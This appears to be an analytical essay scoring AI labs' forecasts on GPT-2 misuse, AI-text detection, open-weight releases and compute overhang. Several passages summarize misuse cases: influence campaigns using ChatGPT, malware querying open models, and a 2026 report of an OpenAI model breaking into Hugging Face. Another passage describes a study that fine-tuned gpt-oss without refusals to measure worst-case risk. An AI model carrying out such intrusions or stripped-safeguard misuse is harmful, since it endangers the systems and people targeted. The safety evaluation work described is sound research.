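The evidence for the claim about imitators is mixed. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had published a model as large as the full version. Some held back deliberately. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted a similar staged release for GROVER, a model that writes news articles. Later in August two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published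 a model similar to the full GPT-2, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI therefore gained about six months before anyone could download a comparable model.

### Four harms at three dates

When OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". None of the four harms had visibly occurred by then. This is weak evidence against the warning, because the public had been able to download the 774-million-parameter version for less than three months and had not had access to the full version at all.

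A better test came after OpenAI released the full model, when anyone could download it and OpenAI could no longer take it back. If GPT-2 itself was dangerous, the harm should have appeared within a year or two. Clark (2024) wrote in *Import AI 375* that all the listed harms did happen, but mostly "with significantly better AI systems that came out far later". Developers have no record of how people use a downloaded model, so some misuse may have gone unnoticed, though large-scale abuse would have been harder to miss.

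In their 2019 report, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the difficulty of getting usable text out of GPT-2 would encourage someone to build a public service for producing it at scale, and that easy tools could enable harm by unskilled people. They called this a substantial threat whose timing was hard to predict. About seven months later, in June 2020, OpenAI itself began offering a similar service for GPT-3, a much more capable successor. Outside developers' software could send requests to the model on OpenAI's servers through an API, though OpenAI could monitor users and cut them off.

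That access gave OpenAI much better evidence than forum monitoring had. OpenAI said in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, published on March 3, 2022, that it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. The review came out less than three weeks after Clark's "two or three more years" ran out, so it is almost exactly the evidence needed to score his prediction at its deadline.

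OpenAI found that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". It had designed its rules and monitoring mainly around misleading political content and malicious software, but the misuse it encountered included spam promoting dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. Because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand, OpenAI also expected these to be the main danger and capped the length of GPT-3's output. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater risk.

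Spam was on the 2019 list, so that part of the warning came true within Clark's deadline. OpenAI did not mention phishing. Racist role-play is abusive text, but the users may never have posted it, so it only partly matches the harm OpenAI had named. OpenAI gave no cases or numbers for fake news or impersonation, although its wording suggests it had caught some people producing disinformation. Only OpenAI holds that evidence, so those two parts of the warning cannot be scored for 2022.

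By 2026 there were detailed public cases of AI misuse. OpenAI began publishing reports on the covert campaigns it finds among its users around April 2024. In June 2026, according to its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, OpenAI banned accounts probably based in China that had generated social media comments and images blaming AI data centers for higher electricity bills. An August case, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), began with AI-generated posts promoting a supposed expert institute in Israel. The investigation led to a website full of copied and misattributed academic work, along with an index of national "sovereignty" that rated Russia favorably. The campaign seems to have had a small audience.

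The most serious cases came on October 8. An Iranian operation used ChatGPT to support seven invented Western journalists, whose names appeared on nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). A Russian operation ran a fake research center in Latin America to damage Ukraine's reputation there and influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 for impact, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

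But the Russian group mostly did not use ChatGPT to write propaganda. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) describes operatives using it to write updates for their bosses. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they also had it make fake leaked documents. But people in Latin America who did not know they were working for Russians produced much of the center's published research, and OpenAI considered this operation the most effective it had disrupted. This fits Socher's 2019 remark fairly well.

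OpenAI sees only the people who use its own products, and it has an interest in showing that it catches offenders. Propagandists can also run open-weight models on their own machines, where no company can observe them. These reports are good evidence that the harms occur, but they can't show how common the harms are.

Clark's 2024 essay is the main evidence that phishing and impersonation of real people had also occurred, but it gives no cases or counts. The invented journalists and forged documents are enough to show impersonation if the term covers anyone pretending to be someone else. If a scorer requires that the person impersonated be real and named, the only evidence is Clark's claim.

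| Harm named in February 2019 | By November 2019 | By March 2022 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading news articles | Did not come true | Cannot be scored | Came true |
| Impersonation online | Did not come true | Cannot be scored | Came true |
| Automated abusive or faked posts | Did not come true | Partly came true | Came true |
| Automated spam and phishing | Did not come true | Partly came true | Came true |

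The results in the last column are less impressive than they look, because a prediction of almost any misuse of a popular technology would come true within seven years if it stated no scale. Nonnecke's unqualified "they will" does equally well on this test. The middle column is better evidence of whether the warning was a good guide to decisions in 2019, and its results are mixed.

Clark's claim about "one or two years" holds up better. If he meant only that language models could produce usable propaganda, the Middlebury experiment had shown this by November 2019, within the first year. That was also a fairly safe prediction, since Clark had already seen what GPT-2 could do. If he meant that professional propagandists would find the models worth using, no public evidence settles whether that had happened by February 2021.

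### The forecast that detection would get harder

One prediction OpenAI made in 2019 is much easier to score because it used the word "expect". OpenAI had trained a detector to tell the full GPT-2's output from ordinary web text, with a detection rate of about 95 percent. Text from larger models was harder to classify, and in November OpenAI wrote that it expected this trend to continue as models grew.

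A detection rate of 95 percent would be close to useless on a social network. Suppose that machines wrote 10,000 of a million posts, and that the detector also wrongly flags 5 percent of human posts. It would catch 9,500 machine posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. OpenAI had estimated in August that a deployed system would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. A detector that was 99.9 percent accurate on both kinds of post would catch 9,990 machine posts and wrongly flag 990 human ones.

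In January 2023, two months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI released a new classifier meant to recognize text from many AI systems. OpenAI reported that it identified 26 percent of the AI-written passages in a test set and wrongly flagged 9 percent of the human-written ones. OpenAI withdrew the classifier that July because of its low accuracy.

The forecast came true, with a Brier score between 0.01 and 0.16. But the fall in the detection rate from 95 to 26 percent exaggerates the trend. The 2019 detector had to recognize text from one model and was trained on that model's output, while the 2023 classifier had to recognize text from many models. One company's failure also does not show that nobody can build a good detector. And OpenAI was extending a trend already visible in its own data, usually the easiest kind of forecast to get right.

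### What the episode taught, and who disagrees

Many researchers thought from the start that OpenAI was exaggerating. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction from academics who work on language. They said the model was nothing special and OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract attention. Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the BBC that OpenAI had a lot of money and produced "a lot of parlour tricks", but he also thought it incredibly important for AI researchers to consider the consequences of their work. An essay in the magazine The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

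The critics were wrong that GPT-2 was nothing special. It was an early version of the technology behind ChatGPT, and Clark recalls that OpenAI already expected scaled-up successors to be much more capable. The critics were closer to the truth about the danger of GPT-2 itself. They also claimed that OpenAI only wanted publicity, but the outcomes provide little evidence about its motive. OpenAI gave journalists a demonstration while withholding the model from other researchers, which is consistent with either seeking headlines or wanting a public debate.

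Clark, who had by then co-founded Anthropic, gave the most useful account of what went wrong. The harms he and his colleagues thought imminent turned out to be further away and, so far, less significant than they had expected. He suggested that they had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model, when hardly any organization had OpenAI's skills. Misuse became common only after companies put simple interfaces on the technology. They also failed to predict that people would fill the internet with low-grade text to make money, which he considered probably the most disruptive use. Apart from synthetic news, they had not run experiments to back up each misuse they listed.

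This is the "right but early" excuse that Tetlock heard from his experts, but Clark treats it as a criticism of himself. He concludes that people who can foresee a harm are still bad at judging when it will come and how severe it will be, which is a serious problem if they use the forecast to justify action now. He also argued against several proposals for strict AI regulation, including licenses for developers. A reader who disagrees with him about regulation can still accept his account of the forecasting errors, since admitting them didn't improve his reputation as a forecaster.

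Clark also doubted that withholding GPT-2 had slowed anyone down. He suspected it had encouraged more people to build and publish similar models to prove OpenAI wrong. Nobody can check this, since OpenAI never tried the alternative. He thought control would have failed anyway. Someone guessed that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and Clark roughly calculated that the same job cost about $250 five years later.

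In March 2025, OpenAI offered a different explanation in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it used to think AGI would arrive in a single sudden jump. It said the only way to prepare for that was to treat present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it had done with GPT-2. It now expected steady progress, in which a lab learns how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one. In the blog commentary *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi quotes a slightly different version of the passage, which describes the caution as "disproportionate to their apparent power". That wording makes the old policy sound more plainly mistaken.

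Miles Brundage, who had helped write the 2019 announcement and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected publicly after leaving the company. He said that the gradual release of GPT-2, with lessons shared at each step, was entirely consistent with OpenAI's current policy and foreshadowed it (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). Many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution at the time. Brundage said that no part of the decision had depended on expecting a sudden jump to AGI.

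The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI's announcement discussed fake news, abuse and norms for publishing research, and it did not mention a sudden jump to AGI. The update in May said that the purpose of staged release was to let people assess the models and evaluate the effects after each stage, which is very close to what OpenAI now calls iterative deployment. (The February announcement had not promised any stages, so Brundage's description fits the period from May onward better.)

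OpenAI's 2025 account is right on one point, that the lab was partly practicing for later models. In November 2019 it completed the last stage of its plan, even though others had already released larger models, to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". But a lab can practice for a danger that it expects to grow gradually. Brundage was involved, so he has a reason to defend the decision, just as OpenAI in 2025 had a reason to prefer a history that makes caution look outdated.

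Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He thought the new account treated concerns as alarmist and demanded overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before a lab could act on them, "otherwise, just keep shipping". Delaying GPT-2 for nine months slowed researchers and lost OpenAI some goodwill. If the harm would have been a hundred times worse than that, even a 1 percent chance of it justified the delay. The decision could therefore have been right even though GPT-2 did little damage. But OpenAI's concern about this model poorly predicted what people would do with it, and a lab that repeats such warnings will find it harder to get people to listen.

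### Scorecard

| Implied forecast, 2019 | Resolution criterion | Verdict | Timing | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People will misuse the full GPT-2 at scale if they can get it | Known large-scale misuse of GPT-2 itself by March 2022 | Did not come true | Harms came mostly with later, better models | None, since OpenAI said only that it could "imagine" misuse |
| Language models will be capable of producing propaganda in one or two years | A working demonstration by February 2021 | Came true | November 2019 | 0.16 to 0.01 |
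| Two or three more years of progress might justify alarm | Public evidence of all four named harms by February 2022 | Partly came true | Spam by March 2022; all four by June 2024, according to Clark | None |
| Withholding the model will limit who reproduces it at first | No comparable public model before OpenAI's own full release | Partly came true | Held for about six months | None |
| Detection will get harder as models grow | A later OpenAI detector does worse than the 95 percent of 2019 | Came true | 2023 | 0.16 to 0.01 |
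| Withholding the model will prevent harm | Comparison with an immediate full release | Cannot be scored | None | None |

### A later restricted release

Anthropic made a similar decision in 2026, when it restricted the release of a model because of cybersecurity concerns. Under Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had equally capable tools.

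Anthropic's reason is easier to check than OpenAI's was. A program's maintainers can usually confirm whether a reported flaw is real, but whether a fake article does any harm depends on who reads it and what they believe. The restriction also gives defenders extra time for a specific job, whereas OpenAI mainly hoped for research and discussion.

The scorer would still need to separate the forecast that the model can find serious flaws, which repairs and independent tests can confirm, from the forecast that restricting access gives defenders a useful head start. For GPT-2, the head start lasted about six months, until two students published a similar model. For Glasswing, the scorer would need to compare the date when attackers first get a model of similar ability with the dates when maintainers fix the flaws. A long list of discovered flaws would not show that the head start was useful, because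 attackers can still exploit a flaw until someone repairs it.

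## The claim that releasing model weights openly would prove unwise

A few years after GPT-2, OpenAI gave up openness as a general policy. In a February 2023 footnote to "Planning for AGI and Beyond", Altman wrote that the company had been "wrong in our original thinking about openness" and had moved from thinking it should release everything to thinking it should "figure out how to safely share access to and benefits of the systems". He added that OpenAI still open-sourced some things and expected "to open source more exciting things in the future". The main text, in Longterm Wiki's copy, also lists open-sourcing models as one way to promote wider use of AI.

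On March 14, OpenAI announced GPT-4 with a paper that gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method. In *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, an interview for The Verge, Vincent asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, why the company had changed its approach. "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," Sutskever replied. He said he fully expected that in a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise".

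Sutskever gave two reasons for the secrecy, competition and safety, and said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He predicted that this would change, and that at some point it would be "quite easy, if one wanted, to cause a great deal of harm" with such models. He also saw "merit" in the argument that if more people could study models, people would learn more about them and therefore about how to protect against them.

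Critics worry that open release is dangerous because a company cannot block users or take a model back once it has published the weights. In Stanford STVP (2024), a transcript on open and closed AI, a main argument for openness is that it stops a few companies from controlling a very powerful technology, and a main argument against it is that a powerful enough model could carry out dangerous projects on its own for anyone who asked.

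OpenAI's leaders claimed that open release of very capable models would make serious harm easy, that everyone would soon agree it was unwise, and that OpenAI would still open-source some things. Any of these claims can be right while the others are wrong. For example, people can stay divided for decades about something that is dangerous.

### Opinion did not converge

If "a few years" means three, Sutskever's deadline passed in March 2026. Moving it to December 2026 does not change the verdict. Requiring literally "everyone" to agree would be too strict. A fair criterion is that the leading AI companies and the American government broadly agree that releasing the weights of capable models is unwise.

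Altman himself moved toward openness in less than two years. On January 31, 2025, when a Reddit user asked about releasing model weights, he replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history here" and needed a different open-source strategy (Willison, 2025). He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that this was not its highest priority. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) linked the remark to the shock that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab with a strong open-weight model, had just given its American rivals.

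The American government did not come to share Sutskever's view either. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open-weight models as a way to strengthen American leadership. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington "debated a ban and declined it" in the summer of 2026, which suggests that some officials were worried but did not prevail.

Chinese companies meanwhile made open weights their main strategy. By August 2026 models from Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek rivaled the top American systems, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Western companies kept releasing weights too. France's Mistral published its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, as The Next Web reported. On December 1 Amazon released Ergo, which it pitched as an American alternative to Chinese models, according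 to The Rundown AI.

Some evidence supports Sutskever. According to Mozilla, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests of ability, were closed on September 1, 2026, and the next four were open. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed. But a company can keep a valuable product secret without thinking that openness is unwise for everyone else.

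A stricter reading of "open-sourcing" supports his forecast a little more. Vincent had asked about GPT-4's missing technical details as well as the model, and many people reserve "open source" for systems whose makers publish enough to rebuild them. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla checked included the full account of training data that the standard definition requires. But the forecast fails on this reading too, because a public consortium in Switzerland published the weights, data and code of its national model, and companies have many reasons besides danger to hide their data, such as copyright lawsuits.

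"Fully expect" is close to the strongest wording a forecaster can use without giving a number. If "expect" means a probability of 0.6 to 0.9, the Brier score is 0.36 to 0.81, and "fully" suggests a score near 0.81. The field was already split when Sutskever spoke, and most early reactions to GPT-4's secrecy were negative. Someone who gave a 5 percent chance of the dispute ending in near-total agreement would have scored 0.0025.

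OpenAI's forecast that its critics would eventually agree worked more as a reply to them than as a justification for its policy. OpenAI could justify the policy without it, because if open release is dangerous, a lab should avoid it whether or not others agree.

### OpenAI returns to open weights

In the spring of 2025 OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, announced that the company would release "a very capable open language model in the coming months". He cited demand from startups and developers, in remarks quoted by Willison (2025). Some wanted to adapt a model to specialized tasks, and others needed to run one on their own machines to keep control of their data. Heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models* reports that OpenAI postponed the release indefinitely in July over security concerns. The delay lasted only a few weeks.

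On August 5, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced two models with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. They were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and the smaller one could run on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI said the larger one nearly matched o4-mini, one of its commercial reasoning models, on core tests.

Altman's 2023 forecast that OpenAI would open-source "more exciting things" therefore came true, about two and a half years later. It gets no Brier score because OpenAI controlled the outcome. It also seems to conflict with Sutskever's forecast, made the following month, that everyone would soon see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. If so, OpenAI had little reason to look forward to doing more of it. The two forecasts could both hold if Altman meant weaker models and Sutskever meant something close to AGI, but neither said so.

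OpenAI explained its return to open weights mostly in political terms. Fortune (2025) quoted Altman as excited about "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values". OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) called AI models "a form of soft power" and predicted that powerful open models would give "swing states" an incentive to build on democratic rather than autocratic AI. It also described support for both open and closed models as "a consistent theme in our work", and listed Whisper, GPT-2 and CLIP as earlier open releases. This claim of consistency is hard to reconcile with Altman's admission, six months earlier, that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history.

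The early evidence is against the "swing states" prediction. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, had open weights. Seven of those eight were Chinese, by Mozilla's count, so at most one was American. OpenAI could fairly reply that developers on one service are a poor stand-in for governments, and that Chinese models might be even further ahead if gpt-oss did not exist. But if OpenAI hopes to shape global standards through wide adoption, it would presumably want to see some sign of that adoption after a year.

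### Evidence on danger

OpenAI's best argument for releasing gpt-oss was an experiment reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by trial and error while it could browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking contests in which it had to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They also made versions that no longer refused harmful requests, as an attacker would.

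Even after this training, the model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" danger level in the company's safety policy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the same level. Three outside expert groups reviewed the method. This evidence is much better than what OpenAI had for GPT-2, because it comes from testing what a hostile user could do with the weights and does not depend on spotting such users later.

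The comparison with other open models is the weaker half of the argument, because small steps can add up, as they could in the staged release of GPT-2. If ten labs in turn each release a model 5 percent better at some dangerous task than the best open model so far, the last will be 63 percent better than the best open model at the start. The result also comes from models of the summer of 2025, and open models have improved greatly since then.

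Capability tests measure what a model can do, and the harm people actually do with downloaded models is hard to trace, though a few cases have come to light. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described LameHug, malicious software that got commands from an open-weight Qwen model and ran them on victims' computers. CERT-UA linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian state hacking group. The commands mostly gathered files and system details, and a competent hacker could have written them in advance, so the model probably added little. The attackers also used the model through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, instead of running it themselves, which made the case easier to trace and would have let the host cut them off.

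A month later the security company ESET found ransomware (software that locks a victim's files for money) that used the smaller gpt-oss model, released by OpenAI three weeks earlier, to write its attack scripts. The ransomware turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. These two cases show that people can build open models into attacks and that at least one hostile group has done so, but they fall well short of the "great deal of harm" that Sutskever had in mind.

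In July 2026 a closed OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which then used a Chinese open-weight model in its defense because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, BNN Bloomberg reported. Keeping the weights secret did not prevent the attack, and the defender benefited from weights that someone else had published. This supports openness, but we can't tell from one case whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall.

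Open models also trail closed ones by very little. Mozilla estimates the gap at a bit over four months, and Hugging Face estimates it at two to five months, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news feed *Open source*. On a test of command-line work, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 88.3 against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although companies ran most such tests on their own models. If the same gap applies to hacking skills, a restricted release such as Project Glasswing gives defenders only a few months before attackers can download a similar model and remove its safeguards.

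It also limits what any one lab can achieve by staying closed. Even if Sutskever was right about the danger, OpenAI's secrecy would delay the harm by only months unless the other labs, including the Chinese ones, also stayed closed.

Sutskever made a narrower prediction in the same month. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why foreign governments weren't using GPT for propaganda, he said he could imagine them trying it with open-source models and expected they would be interested in doing so in the future. Governments have become interested in AI propaganda, but how much of that propaganda comes from open models is unknown.

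The verdict on the danger forecast is "cannot be scored". Sutskever said "at some point", so a lack of harm by 2026 could not refute his forecast, and the known misuse is far from enough to confirm it. His case would be stronger if investigators traced a large attack to an open model and showed that the attackers could not have carried it out with other tools.

### Meta goes the other way, and comes back

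The best-known argument for openness is an open letter that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He compared AI to operating systems, where the free system Linux had overtaken closed rivals. He argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them and no single company would control them. The letter also contained two forecasts that can be checked. Meta expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025, and Zuckerberg believed that most developers would begin to use mainly open models.

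The first prediction did not come true. Griffin and Wagner (2026) write in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* that Llama "ultimately underwhelmed Silicon Valley". Chan (2026) writes in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* that Meta struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Zuckerberg wrote "expect", so his Brier score is the same as Sutskever's, 0.36 to 0.81. Someone who gave Meta the same chance as each of those three rivals, 0.25, would have scored 0.06.

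The second forecast was more accurate. In Mozilla's 2026 survey, 79 percent of developers used open models and 71 percent used closed ones, with half using both. In August 2026 an open model led OpenRouter in number of requests for the first time. But developers put open models into finished products less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points. Both sources may also overstate the use of open models, because Mozilla campaigns for open source and OpenRouter's data excludes everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Zuckerberg's forecast of what developers would want partly came true, but mostly because of models from DeepSeek and other Chinese labs, which he had not predicted developers would choose.

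In July 2025, a year after the letter, he wrote that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* noted that OpenAI's release came soon after this statement, so the two companies nearly swapped positions within a week. Meta had also hired an expensive new research team, whose first major model, Muse Spark, was closed.

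In 2025, Zuckerberg gave safety as a reason for Meta to hold some models back. On August 10, 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, and Zuckerberg promised to open the much stronger Muse Spark 1.2. In *The Future is for Everyone*, published the same day, he gave safety as a reason to spread models. He named "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and called it problematic to think that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe.

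Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) followed on October 15. The model has 816 billion parameters, and Meta advertised that it runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, it needs about 816 gigabytes, which fits in their combined 1,024. People can therefore run a very capable model at home. Meta's use of "US" in the title is also a tacit admission that the best open models are Chinese.

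Meta said that it had given the model extra safety training because its weights would be open, and that the model had met the thresholds in Meta's own safety framework. It published detailed results and said a full evaluation report would come "soon", after a release that it could not undo. The announcement does not mention a test like the one Wallace and colleagues ran, in which the lab first removes the safeguards. Without such a test, good safety results only show how the model behaves for people who don't modify it.

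Meta's caution in 2025 implied a forecast that more capable models would bring dangers serious enough to justify keeping some of them closed. This forecast cannot be scored, for much the same reasons as Sutskever's. Meta's later conduct does show that the warning committed it to little. Fifteen months later, it released the weights of a model far more capable than any Llama, without explaining which of the new safety concerns had proved manageable.

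### Did each policy simply suit the business?

Commercial interest would explain all these changes more simply. OpenAI earns money by selling access to its models, so publishing the best ones would give away its product. Meta earns money from advertising and has often been behind, so it loses little revenue by releasing free models, which also weaken its rivals. On this account, OpenAI opened some weights after free Chinese models began winning over developers, and Meta closed its models when it hoped to lead and reopened them once it no longer did.

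The details fit fairly well. OpenAI gave away models weaker than the best ones it sold, and its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists he saw them as "complementary to our other products", according to VentureBeat. Meta's 2026 license has what it calls "limited commercial terms", which let many developers, though apparently not all, use Muse Spark Open for free. Zuckerberg also had investors to convince. 金融界's *Meta押注“开放权重”AI* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, says he hoped to show progress that would justify capital spending of up to $145 billion that year.

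Neither company has really denied the commercial motive. Sutskever said in 2023 that competition was a stronger motive than safety. Zuckerberg argued in a 2024 letter that openness made business sense because Meta did not sell access to models and did not want to depend on a rival's closed system. This is less true now that Meta offers developers its own API and a coding product. Both companies claim that what serves their commercial interest serves the public interest too. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that open or closed was "a false choice" and that the world needed both. Zuckerberg replied to the closed labs that AI built mainly for companies and governments would shift power away from individuals.

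The safety and commercial explanations predict much the same behavior for gpt-oss, which was both below OpenAI's danger threshold and weaker than o3. Their predictions differ more for GPT-4. By August 2025 OpenAI was giving away a model that beat GPT-4o, GPT-4's successor, on a test of health questions. If a model that good was safe to publish, then danger from the model itself was probably a poor reason for refusing even to describe GPT-4 two years earlier. OpenAI could reasonably answer that it knew less in 2023 and had not yet developed its worst-case tests. But this also fits Sutskever's account, in which safety was the smaller reason at the time and would matter more later.

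A better test would be a model that is safe to release openly according to the company's own evaluations but still earns the company a lot of money. If the company released the weights, the commercial explanation would look weaker. It would be good evidence for the safety explanation if a company kept a commercially useless model closed even though doing so hurt its reputation.

### Scorecard

| Implied forecast | Resolution criterion | Verdict | Timing | Brier score |
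|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: everyone will see that open-sourcing AI is unwise | Leading labs and the US government broadly agree by March 2026 | Did not come true | Still not true in December 2026 | 0.36 to 0.81 |
| OpenAI, 2023: capable open models will make great harm easy | Investigators trace large-scale harm to open weights that other tools could not have caused | Cannot be scored | No date given | None |
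| OpenAI, 2023: it will open-source more exciting things | A new open-weight language model within three years | Came true | August 2025 | None, since OpenAI decides |
| OpenAI, 2025: American open models will draw others to build on them | American models have a large share of open-weight use on OpenRouter after a year | Did not come true | At most one of the eight leading open models in August 2026 | None, since OpenAI spoke only of an incentive |
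| Meta, 2024: Llama will become the most advanced in the industry | A Llama model leads general rankings by the end of 2025 | Did not come true | Meta's leading models are now the Muse series | 0.36 to 0.81 |
| Meta, 2024: most developers will mainly use open models | Surveys and usage data by late 2026 | Partly came true | An open model first led OpenRouter's requests in August 2026 | None |
| Meta, 2025: new dangers will justify keeping some models closed | Evidence that a model Meta withheld would have caused serious harm | Cannot be scored | Meta opened a far stronger model in October 2026 | None |

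## The claim that building AI sooner would make its progress more gradual

OpenAI also changed its position on speed. In its 2018 charter, it said it was concerned about the last stage of AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It said that if a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

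By February 2023 Altman saw advantages in AGI arriving early. He wrote that it could come soon or far in the future, and that takeoff, the period in which AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it, could be slow or fast. Of the four combinations, "many of us" thought the safest was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". Shorter timelines seemed "more amenable to coordination" and, because there would be less of a "compute overhang", more likely to lead to a slow takeoff. The Alignment Forum's copy of the statement, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, has the full passage.

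This was only a partial reversal. Altman still cited the charter's promise and thought that labs would probably need to slow down together "at critical junctures", so OpenAI could move quickly at first and slow down later without contradicting either document. But OpenAI had warned in 2018 about having too little time, and five years later it argued that building AI early would make it safer. OpenAI also didn't apply the new view consistently. Its GPT-4 paper, published the next month, has a section on how OpenAI had postponed the release to reduce acceleration.

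Altman predicted that developing AI earlier would lead to a slower takeoff and that it would make coordination easier. We can also check whether a lab acts on his reasoning, because a lab that accepts it should not rush to increase the world's supply of AI chips.

### How a delay could cause a jump

Compute overhang is a stock of computing power larger than current AI development uses, which would allow a sudden jump once someone uses it. Suppose the compute a leading project can afford triples every year, and the largest project today uses one unit. If development continues, later projects use 3, 9, 27, 81 and 243 units, and developers have a year to study each model before the next one. If everyone stops training larger models for five years while the chip factories keep running, the first project after the halt can go from 1 unit to 243 at once. The hardware is the same either way, but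 after the halt nobody has built or studied the four models in between. Those models matter because developers can predict fairly well how much better a larger model will be at guessing the next word, but much less well which new abilities it will have.

Tripling is a reasonable figure for recent years. *AI scaling*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year.

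Algorithms improve too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, so each year developers need a sixth as much compute to get the same result. If a five-year halt stopped only the large training runs and researchers kept up that rate, efficiency would rise 7,776-fold. Combined with the extra chips, this would give the first project after the halt the equivalent of about 1.9 million times as much compute as the last one before it.

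That number is surely too high, because researchers need some large runs to find out which ideas work at scale. But many ideas don't need large runs. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in two well-known models and estimated how much compute their inventors had needed. He concluded that caps on compute alone would be unlikely to slow such innovation much.

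The example also depends on a halt not affecting the chip industry, although AI developers pay for much of that industry's growth. If their orders stopped and affordable compute grew by only 40 percent a year, hardware would account for about a fivefold jump after five years, instead of a 243-fold one. And governments strong enough to enforce a halt could presumably also enforce a gradual restart, limiting each project to a threefold increase per year. In its own statement, OpenAI suggested that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast their compute grows. A gradual restart would be hard to enforce only if compute had become so cheap that small groups could build dangerous systems undetected.

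### Two meanings of compute overhang

Readers of Altman's statement soon found that they meant different things by "overhang." Some, and probably Altman, meant hardware that piles up while nobody uses it for AI. Others meant how much further a developer could scale up when someone discovers how to build AGI. One reader pointed out that Altman seemed to have it backwards in this second sense, because if AGI came very soon, labs would still be far from the limit of what they could buy and the overhang would be large.

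Suppose the world has 100 units of AI chips today, the largest project uses 5 of them, and the total stock triples every year.

| When someone discovers how to build AGI | World's AI chips | Largest project | Room for a sudden increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 5 | 20-fold |
| In five years, after the largest project has grown to use half of all chips | 24,300 | 12,150 | 2-fold |
| In five years, after a halt | 24,300 | 5 | 4,860-fold |

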